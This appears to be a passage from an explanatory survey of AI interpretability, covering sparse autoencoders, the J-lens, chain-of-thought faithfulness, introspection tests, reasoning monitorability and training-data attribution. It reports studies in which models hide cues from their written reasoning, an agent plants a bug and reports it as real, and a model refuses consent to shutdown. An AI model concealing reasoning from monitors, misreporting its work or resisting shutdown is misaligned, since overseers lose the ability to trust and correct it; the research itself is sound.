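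Lindsey and colleagues think there is a significant chance that a search of a model's internal workings will miss a dangerous computation, so a search that finds nothing should reassure people only modestly.

### Two challenges to sparse features

Two studies from 2025 raised doubts about sparse autoencoders, on which much of this work builds. One of them, *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, by Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, compared them with a much simpler tool, the linear probe. A probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, with weights fitted to labelled examples. Probes detected harmful intent in users' requests almost perfectly, even in kinds of request absent from their training examples. A detector based on the best single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. One based on about 20 features could, but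 it did clearly worse than the probes on unfamiliar kinds of request. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half of the gap. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

The autoencoders probably did worse because they discard part of the activation, including some useful information. But the comparison gave probes an advantage, because the researchers knew beforehand what they were looking for and had examples of it. Nobody can fit a probe for a concept they have not thought of. A probe can also pick up information that is present in the model but plays no part in its answer. The result is therefore evidence against using autoencoders to detect known concepts, but weaker evidence about whether they can help discover unknown ones.

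The other study, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* by Thomas Heap and colleagues, repeats Adebayo's idea on language models. They trained autoencoders on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They scored the features with a standard automated procedure, in which a language model writes a description of each feature and the software checks how well the description predicts where the feature is active. Features from random models scored about as well as those from trained models.

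This happens because random weights scramble the input but do not erase it. A feature can therefore still track a particular word, which makes it very easy to describe. A good score shows that someone can describe a feature, but not that the model has learned the concept or uses it. The finding undermines claims that rest on labels alone. It undermines the Dallas experiment much less, because relabelling a random network's features would not make it answer "Sacramento".

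### Reading the words a model is disposed to say

A newer method from Anthropic takes its labels from the model's own vocabulary, so nobody has to invent them. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. (The title refers to a theory of human consciousness. The evidence about explanation does not depend on that comparison.)

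At each token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. After the final layer, a fixed matrix W_U converts the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The J-lens estimates how a small change at an earlier layer ℓ would affect the final list:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is its final value at the same token or a later one. The fraction is a table of slopes, each giving the change in one entry of h_final,t′ per unit change in one entry of h_ℓ,t. E is the average over tokens and 1,000 prompts. To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ, normalise the result and apply W_U, which gives a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. The averaging is meant to separate a general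 tendency to produce a word from effects specific to one context.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 when given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens readout at the middle layers includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the answer became 6. They repeated this on 50 prompts with a hidden intermediate step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

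Such a result could also arise if the spider direction overlaps with the direction for "8", so that swapping the animals also swaps the numbers. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the answers directly and compared the depths at which each swap worked. The animal swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer.

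A further experiment is more persuasive because it represents the concepts without the J-lens. For each hidden concept, the researchers averaged the activations over many prompts that implied it, then split the average into a part that a few J-lens directions could rebuild and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance. Across 90 prompts, swapping that part alone changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time, while swapping the much larger remainder did so 28% of the time. That second rate fell to 6% when the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-lens directions at later layers. So a small part of the representation has most of the causal effect in this kind of reasoning.

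### Where a readout can mislead

The same paper gives a good example of why a readout should not be taken as an explanation. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the J-lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all these tasks, although swapping it changed only some of the answers. An auditor who saw the word in the last task could plausibly but wrongly conclude that it was guiding the prose.

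Swaps also fail fairly often. In one test, the researchers replaced countries, months, animals and number words in prompts that asked about them, such as questions about France's capital or language. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The lens can only name concepts that have a single-token name, so "prompt injection" appears as two words. It produces an unordered list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear without any sign of how they relate. Some readouts make no sense. The lens shows almost nothing in roughly the first third of the layers, and the researchers do not know whether this is due to the model or the lens. They recommend the lens as an aid to auditors but don't claim that it would reveal every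 bad plan, since well-practised behaviour may bypass these directions.

They also tried to change behaviour through the same directions. They took transcripts in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one itself, and asked Haiku 4.5 to write the agent's progress report. On a scale where 1 means presenting the fake bug as real, its reports averaged 0.25. They then trained the model to write an ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted it, without training it on the reports. The score fell to 0.07, and words such as "honestly" became more prominent in the readout before the model wrote anything. Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the score to 0.22, but had no effect on the model without this training. On a second benchmark, about professional advice with a hidden agenda, removing the directions undid only part of the improvement.

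### An outside check

Nearly all of these figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, whose weights are not public. But the company invited outside reviews and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One reviewer, Neel Nanda, leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and had taken part in DeepMind's study of autoencoders and probes. He and two junior researchers used 25 short prompts to rebuild the lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with open weights.

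Their results were mixed. The tests on multilingual text and misspelt words succeeded. Swapping the item represented inside the model had the expected effect, but only weakly. The tests on planning rhymes and multi-step arithmetic failed, possibly because Qwen is a weaker model or because of mistakes in the experiment. On questions with a hidden intermediate step, swapping that step seemed to work, but the team then found that swapping the answer directly always worked better. Nanda suspects that their questions were too easy and involved pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are related anyway. Anthropic had ruled out related directions as the explanation for Claude's results, but they remain a possible explanation for Qwen's.

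Nanda was nevertheless convinced that models keep intermediate results in some shared internal format and that the J-lens gives partial access to it. He expected the lens to produce false alarms and omissions, and would use it to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them. He was more sceptical of experiments that remove directions and then let the model write at length, because the removal may just prevent the model from using certain words. He also thought that many theories could have inspired the training experiment, so its success is weak evidence for this one.

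His team's discovery on Qwen shows how hard it is to confirm a finding. Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared in the readout after ambiguous sentences, including puns. When the team pushed the activations away from the directions for these tokens, the model missed the pun more often, as expected if the directions help with interpretation. But removing the directions had little effect. The removal may have been incomplete, or the push may have damaged something else. The team calls the finding preliminary.

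By November 2026, other researchers were using the lens in their own studies. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), for example, uses it to describe in words how a model's internal states differ between languages. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses it to compare language models with vision models. Computing power is not a major obstacle. Nanda reports that building a lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion weights took about an hour on eight high-end chips, though his team did little to verify the lens. Access is a bigger obstacle, because only the developer, or someone the developer gives access, can build a lens for a model with closed weights.

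### Rudin's case for models that need no explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks important decisions about people should rely on interpretable models instead of explanations of opaque ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argued that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the model everywhere, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. A user who has only the explanation cannot tell which cases it gets wrong. The argument applies fairly well to attribution graphs, which describe an imperfect copy of the model.

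Rudin's other main claim is that simple models often predict about as well as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised variables, such as age or number of previous offences. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and which can draw on more than a hundred facts about a person. A program called CORELS found three rules that did about as well on data from Florida. They predict a new arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, or is 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. Otherwise they predict none. Defendants can check whether the court has their age right, and can argue that age should not count at all. Rudin proposed that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable one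 performs equally well.

Defenders of language models reply that this condition fails for open-ended language tasks. A job seeker's letter is free text rather than a row of variables, and no short list of rules can summarise it, translate it or draft a reply. Nobody has shown an interpretable model that does these things nearly as well as an opaque one. People who want a machine to do this work therefore have to accept an opaque model, and a partial explanation of it is better than none.

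The reply is correct about summarising and drafting, but many organisations also use language models in procedures that end in a decision with few options, such as whether to suspend a payment. Those tasks can be divided. The model extracts the relevant facts from a letter, for instance that the writer missed an appointment on 3 March and enclosed a medical certificate. A caseworker checks those facts against the letter, and published rules determine what follows. The extraction is still opaque, but a person can correct it without knowing anything about the model's weights.

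Readable rules can be bad or fail to match the law, and Deloitte reported faults in Australia's welfare software. But reviewers could compare that code with the Act. If a language model had been deciding whom to penalise, reviewers would have had no such text to compare, and even an attribution graph would have helped with perhaps one decision in four.

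## Whether a model's own explanations can be trusted

Asking a model to explain itself takes much less work than tracing its computation, and it requires no access to the weights. If the welfare office's model writes a paragraph about a job seeker's letter before marking the letter urgent, that paragraph is a chain of thought. If the caseworker later asks why the letter is urgent, the model's reply is a justification after the fact. If she asks whether the model was unsure, its answer is a report on its own internal state.

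A chain of thought can help cause the answer, because the model reads its own text as it continues writing. It is faithful if the answer depends on the written steps in the way they imply and the text leaves out nothing that decided the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested this dependence by editing the text, for instance by adding a mistake, and checking whether the answer changed. The effect varied greatly between tasks, as Young notes in *Lie to Me* (2026). If an added mistake doesn't change the answer, the model may have reached the answer another way or corrected the mistake without writing that down.

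A justification that a model writes after its answer cannot have caused that answer. It is faithful only if it correctly describes the computation that produced the answer, and the model may have little information about that computation.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for a model's report on its own internal state. The report must be true, and it must depend on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different report. The model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier output. It must also represent the state as something going on inside it, rather than just having an impulse to produce a certain word.

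Researchers often treat chains of thought as explanations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought presented them as a way to make a model interpretable. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did so.

### The hint experiment

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the usual test of whether a model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A. The models were then more likely to choose A on a new question, and the reasons they gave never mentioned the pattern. These models predate the use of reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models" that write long chains of thought.

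Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, illustrate the procedure with a question about which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. The model correctly answers A, Mississippian. The researchers ask again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, Hohokam. They keep the case only if the model switches to B, since otherwise the cue made no visible difference. Models also switch by chance, in about 1–5% of cases, so the researchers chose cues that work more often than that. Finally, a second model reads the chain of thought and judges whether it attributes the switch to the professor. Merely repeating the professor's opinion is not enough. The result is a simple fraction:

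faithfulness rate = switched answers whose chain of thought acknowledges the cue ÷ all switched answers

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 59% with the professor cue. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but lacks the reasoning training, scored 7%. When the cue was a user's follow-up question, "Are you sure?", every model scored close to zero.

Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a larger test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six types of hint and multiple-choice questions from MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science). According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

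Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with open weights, some of them released as recently as early 2026. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The text hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases:

| Hint | What the prompt claims | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
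| Metadata | A tag attached to the question contains this answer | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

The sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to position A, changed too few answers to be useful. Models acknowledged hints that suggested cheating more often than hints that appealed to authority or to their own past answers. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size barely predicted them.

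These numbers depend heavily on how the hint is worded and how acknowledgement is judged. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly double Chen's figure, but Young used blunter hints and a more generous definition of acknowledgement. His second scoring method, which searched for keywords first, raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6% and the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%, presumably because many reasoning chains mention the professor without admitting that his opinion determined the answer. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing models within one study than for tracking progress across studies.

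Young also did a rough keyword count, which found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the information. A more mundane explanation is that the prompt asked for exactly one answer, and a short reply may give no reasons. In either case, a user who sees only a reply that omits the hint doesn't learn about it.

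Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports the same problem without them. One sign is that a model answers yes to both "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" and gives a different argument each time, at least one of which was made to fit the answer.

### A correct sum with a false account

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds 36 and 59 to get 95. Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel routes in their attribution graph for this sum. One estimates the size of the result and leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other uses only the last digits. In that route, a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two routes point to 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

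When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. This explanation is partly right, since the model does combine the 6 with the 9, but it leaves out the estimate and adds a carrying step that does not appear in the graph.

The last-digit feature was also active while the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year 1995 can be worked out from the volume number and the journal's founding date. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, so the feature does determine the last digit. However, the graph shows only part of the computation, and some carrying may happen elsewhere.

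The model's explanation of how it adds differs from its actual method because it learned to explain sums from text in which people explain them, while optimisation shaped its method of adding without reference to those explanations. A correct answer is therefore not evidence that the model's explanation of it is true.

A chain of thought can also misdescribe how a model reached its answer. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test in which Claude was asked for the cosine of a large number. Claude wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. That alone is weak evidence, since their method misses much of what happens inside the model. There is stronger evidence from trials where they gave Claude a hint about the answer, because it sometimes worked backwards and chose intermediate steps that would lead to that answer.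 On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the internal steps matched the written ones.

### Reports on internal states

To check whether a model's report about itself is true, a researcher needs to know what state the model is in. Lindsey solved this by putting it there. To obtain a direction for "bread", for example, he recorded the model's activations after "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added this direction v to the activations h while the model answered a question:

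h′ = h + s·v

The strength s was usually 2. In the prompt, the experimenters told the model that a researcher might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes before the injected word appeared in its own text and named the concept correctly.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 control trials without an injection, they never claimed to detect one. Lindsey also checked whether injections make a model more likely to say yes to any question, by injecting the same directions while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The models did not say yes more often.

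In this set-up, then, a "yes" is fairly strong evidence of an injection, but a "no" is only weak evidence against one. If an injection occurs in half of all trials and the model misses 80% of them, a "no" lowers the probability of an injection only slightly, from 50% to about 44%. Some of the misses were odd. For example, when "ocean" was injected, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

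The reports also depended on the model being told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injection. Even the successful replies contained details that he could not check, such as how the thought felt, and he warns that the model may have made these up.

Lindsey also tested how the model justifies its output after the fact. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Normally the model called the word an accident. If he had also injected the "bread" direction at an earlier point in the conversation, the model tended to accept the word as intended and explain why. It was evidently consulting its earlier activations as well as the text, so its explanation was not pure invention. But the explanation was still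 false, because Lindsey had chosen the word.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect in open models, with unstable results. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a Llama model with 70 billion weights detected injections with 75.2% accuracy, which fell to 37.9% when the prompt included a document about introspection in language models. The document helped a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. A caseworker who asks a model whether it was unsure cannot know whether that model, with that prompt, reports its own states accurately.

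### The dispute over chains of thought as evidence

The best argument for reading chains of thought is that models need them for some tasks. A standard language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces the next token. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by about 40 researchers from competing laboratories and outside groups, argues that some hard tasks therefore force a model to reason in text that people can inspect. The paper accepts that the text is incomplete but considers it useful for spotting an intention to misbehave.

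METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested the argument with harder hints. The hints in the earlier experiments were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR wrote 131 hints and attached them to mathematics problems that the models could not otherwise solve. Many of the hints took some working out, such as an email exchange containing a brainteaser. A model plausibly hid both its steps and its use of the hint in only three of the 21,272 runs where the hint was too complex to use without written steps.

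This result uses a relaxed standard. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that in a dream it had to multiply 8 by 2 and then add 7, METR counts the chain as faithful because the calculation is readable, even though the model has misdescribed its source. Under the strict standard of the hint experiments, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, models were unreliable even with complex clues. The finding also partly follows from how the cases were selected, since a model that can't decode a clue without writing must write something to use it. METR did establish that the writing was readable, but it needed a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues consistently.

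A second model that saw the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue, identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of the honest runs. Its usefulness depends on how common using a clue is. If one run in 100 used a clue, 10,000 runs would produce about 99 correct alarms and 376 false ones.

The most obvious objection is that an explanation can omit any influence the model doesn't need to work through in writing, and unfair treatment is often this simple. For example, a model can mark letters as less urgent when the sender has a foreign name without writing out any reasoning. METR's result is therefore reassuring about elaborate plans, but much less so about this kind of bias. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the inference from the hint experiments, arguing that no short narrative can include everything in a model's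 computation and that leaving out a hint does not make the rest false. This is a fair defence of what an explanation does include, but it doesn't help a job seeker whose name affected the decision and was left out of the explanation.

Training can make the omissions worse. Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as a stand-in for the reward models that developers use in training, and had it grade pairs of responses, only one of which mentioned the cue. It strongly preferred the responses that left the cue out. A grader who doesn't know that the answer has switched will tend to reward a tidy argument over a hesitant one that defers to a professor. The evidence is indirect, since nobody outside the companies can test their real reward models. Rewarding only correct answers doesn't remove the problem either. When Chen and colleagues trained models in settings that rewarded exploiting a hint, the models learned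 to exploit it but mentioned it less than 2% of the time, according to Young.

The argument from hard tasks also assumes that models have to reason in text, but developers can change that. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, so it can take more steps without writing them down. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used this design in GPT-6 Astra. The safety researchers it interviewed were worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard. Separately, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that Astra's monitorability, meaning how well others can detect misbehaviour from its chain of thought, was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

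In a talk published as *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak proposed that developers measure monitorability and consider the results when they train and release models. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers two such measures, which any capable language model can score. Legibility is whether a person can follow the chain of thought, and coverage is whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. If coverage falls while the answers stay correct, the model is probably doing more of its reasoning without writing it down.

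## Tracing an answer to training data

Even a complete and accurate account of a model's reasoning would not show where the model learned what it used. Training-data attribution is meant to fill that gap by linking an output to particular texts in the training data. People want such links for different purposes, and each purpose may require a different document. A novelist may ask whether a chatbot's story copies her book, a developer may look for the pages that led to a false answer, and a caseworker may want a source that confirms a benefit rate.

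### Resemblance, influence and support

A training text resembles an answer if the two share words or meaning. It influenced the answer if training without it would have changed the probability the model assigns to the answer. It supports the answer if it states or implies that the answer is true.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, studied facts recalled by a model with 8 billion weights that they had trained on 365 million web passages. The model correctly completed the prompt "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of" with "Addis Ababa". The passage their method ranked as most influential is a biography of a different man, Alemayehu Mariam, who teaches political science in California. They suggest that in such cases the model has little information about the person and its answer is a guess based on associations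 between names and nationalities. An obituary of Shumye would have supported the answer, whereas a list of race entrants with the line "Alemayehu Shumye, Addis Ababa" would have closely resembled it without giving any information about his death.

Across 5,415 facts, the method that was better at finding supporting passages was again worse at finding influential ones. BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, ranked a supporting passage in its top ten for 84.5% of the facts. TrackStar, the team's method for estimating influence, did so for 51.5%. To measure influence, the team gave the finished model one more training step on a retrieved passage. This raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points for TrackStar's passages and 0.83 for BM25's.

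That test measures how a passage would affect the model now, which may differ from how it affected the model during training. If the model learned a fact early, more training on a passage that states it will improve the model little. TrackStar found more supporting passages as the models grew and trained for longer, so the passages that influence an answer and those that support it may overlap more in today's larger models.

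### Influence functions

The direct way to measure influence is to retrain the model without a document and compare the results. Since training a large model even once costs millions of dollars, researchers estimate the difference with influence functions, a technique from statistics:

I = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Here θ* is the list of trained weights, z is one training text, and L is the model's loss on that text. f measures the answer of interest, usually as the logarithm of its probability. ∇ stands for a gradient, which lists how fast a quantity changes as each weight changes. H, the Hessian, is a table of the curvature of the average training loss, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. A new text can move the weights further where the loss curves gently. The raised T means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the products to get a single number. With N training texts, adding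 another copy of z changes f by about I/N, and removing z changes it by about −I/N.

Suppose a model has a single weight θ and gives "debt" the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) after the words "the court set aside the". Its training data are 100 sentences that begin this way, 20 of which end in "debt", so training settles on p = 0.20. The influence of one more sentence ending in "debt" follows from three numbers:

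- The slope of ln p, which measures the answer, is 1 − p = 0.8.
- The slope of the loss on the new sentence, −ln p, is −0.8.
- The curvature of the average loss is p(1 − p) = 0.16.

The influence is −0.8 × (1/0.16) × (−0.8) = 4. Dividing by 100 gives a rise of 0.04 in ln p, which takes p from 0.200 to about 0.208. Retraining on all 101 sentences gives 21/101, which is also about 0.208. A sentence with any other ending has an influence of −1 and lowers ln p by about 0.01.

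In a real model, H has a row and a column for every weight, so nobody can compute its inverse exactly. The formula also assumes that training reached the lowest possible loss, but developers usually stop earlier. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) used an approximation that treats the layers as independent and applied it to language models with up to 52 billion weights. The largest model previously studied with influence functions was a vision model with 300 million weights.

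One test answer was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million weights, the most influential texts shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but were unrelated to its subject. In the 52-billion-weight model, the top text was a science fiction scene in which a ship's computer asks its crew why they have to leave. For the plotted answers, no single text would have raised the log probability by as much as 1, far less than the model needed to learn to produce the whole answer. Most answers therefore seem to draw on many texts, each with a small effect.

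Grosse and colleagues compared these estimates with a substitute for retraining, the change in a finished model when an optimiser adjusts it to fit a text better while keeping its weights and outputs close to their current values. The estimates agreed well with the substitute, but the team did not test how well the substitute matches real training. A year later, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed approximation errors, fine-tuning that may not have converged, and the loose connection between changes in weights and changes in behaviour.

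### Tests by retraining

Researchers check attribution methods in two ways, according to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026). They can retrain models on subsets of the data and compare the results with the method's predictions, or test whether the method ranks known supporting texts first. The ranking check assumes that supporting texts are the influential ones, which the Shumye example shows can be wrong. Retraining is the better check, but it is affordable only for models far smaller than commercial ones.

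Influence functions do well in such tests when they select large groups of texts. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for sentences that help a model learn a grammatical pattern without containing it. For each of 15 patterns, they removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences, about 2.5% of a Wikipedia corpus, and trained a new model from scratch. Accuracy on the pattern always fell further than when they removed similar sentences at random, by a median of 12 points. Removing sentences chosen for their shared vocabulary reduced accuracy less, so the influence scores reflected more than overlapping words.

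Results for single documents are much less stable. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC, a 2025 method that works backwards through the updates made during training instead of starting from the finished model alone. The researchers removed sets of 512-token training blocks, retrained, and compared the predicted effects with the actual ones on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Over 100-step stretches of training, MAGIC scored between 0.86 and 0.99 on a model with 152 million weights. Over the full training of a smaller model, it scored about 0.2, which was statistically indistinguishable from chance.

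Even the accurate rankings held only for one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the new ranking of the same blocks barely correlated with the old one. The effects of whole categories of data were more consistent. Without worked arithmetic examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after random deletions, although this was partly because the examples had the same format as the test. If large models behave similarly, a book's share of the credit for an answer would change from one training run to another, which is a serious problem for any scheme to pay authors according to influence scores.

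Facts are especially hard to trace. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) trained one model on Wikipedia and another on a version without the sentences that mention both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. The filter also removed sentences that mention only one part, if its name was fairly rare. The first model had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts tested, and only 261 of those disappeared in the second. Some of the others may have survived because the filter missed sentences, or because the model could guess them. For each fact that disappeared, the study checked the ten texts with the highest influence scores. At best, about a quarter of these texts mentioned both names. Many mentioned just one, which could still make the model more likely to produce that name.

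New attribution methods keep appearing. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) trains one copy of a model towards an answer and another away from it, then ranks training texts by how much the loss on each text changes. Methods can also disagree, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim about the data. In a copyright dispute, both the developer and the author suing it would have a motive to do this.

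### Searching for exact matches with OLMoTrace

Looking for shared wording is much easier than estimating influence, and it works on the full training data of a large model. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton et al., 2025) is a public tool that compares answers from the Allen Institute's OLMo models with all the data they were trained on, which for the largest model is 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

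The tool first finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the data, without crossing the end of a sentence. It keeps about one stretch for every 20 tokens of the answer, favouring long stretches of uncommon words, and fetches up to ten documents for each. It then merges overlapping stretches and excerpts from the same document, and uses BM25 to rank the documents by relevance to the whole conversation. The search is fast because an index lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so the tool can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. In a test on 98 conversations, searching and fetching took 4.46 seconds on average.

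Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the relevance of the documents from 0 to 3. The top document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50, so many were only partly relevant. The tool is still useful for checking facts. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user could open a matching web page and judge whether to trust it.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the answer or as a citation for it. Many pages mention the Space Needle and the fair, and the model would probably have written the same sentence without any one of them. It may have learned the fact mainly from pages that word it differently, which an exact search misses. A page can also contain the matching words while denying the claim. To show that the matching pages caused the answer, someone would have to retrain the model without them and check whether the answer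 changes.

Small edits can also hide a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed identifiers, such as variable names. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of seven tokens, but on fragments longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source far lower than the paper's own system did. The test was preliminary and evaluated a competing tool, but the explanation that each renamed identifier interrupts the match is convincing.

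### Memorised passages

A long match between an answer and the training data is much stronger evidence of a connection than a short one. Researchers test for memorisation by giving a model the beginning of a passage and calculating the probability that it continues with exactly the original words. The passage counts as extractable if this probability reaches a chosen threshold.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) applied this test to Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with public weights. With τ at 50%, 43.26% of a *Harry Potter* book was extractable, and with τ at 1%, 90.89% was. Even 1% is a very high probability for an exact continuation. A model that gave each correct token a probability of one half would reproduce a 50-token continuation about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. To reach 1%, it would have to give each correct token a probability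 of about 0.91 on average. The researchers accepted no threshold below 0.1%. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes later work in which some of the same researchers set the threshold using text outside the training data, which shows how high p can get without memorisation.

Exact matching undercounts memorised text, because a model may reproduce a page with one comma changed. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) therefore adds up the probabilities of all continuations within a set distance of the original. For commercial models, *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) counts a reproduction only if it is close to the book and long enough that memorisation is overwhelmingly the most plausible explanation. This rule will miss some memorised text, but it should exclude short phrases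 that match by coincidence.

A successful extraction is good evidence that the passage was in the training data, but it doesn't identify the source, which could be an e-book or a fan site. *Harry Potter* is copied so widely that its figures are a poor guide to an average novel. A failed extraction is weaker evidence that a book was absent, because a model can learn a plot or a style from a book without memorising its sentences.

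### When developers keep the data private

If both the weights and the data are closed, an outsider can only prompt the model and compare its answers with texts she already has. She may be able to show that her book was in the training data, but can never rule it out. No one outside OpenAI can search the company's data for the pages that contributed to Deloitte's invented titles, and the European summaries do not list individual documents.

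With public weights, the novelist could estimate her book's influence on an answer, but a high score would not show that the developer had used the book, because the formula gives the effect of adding a text whether or not it was in the training data. She also couldn't compare her book with texts she has never seen.

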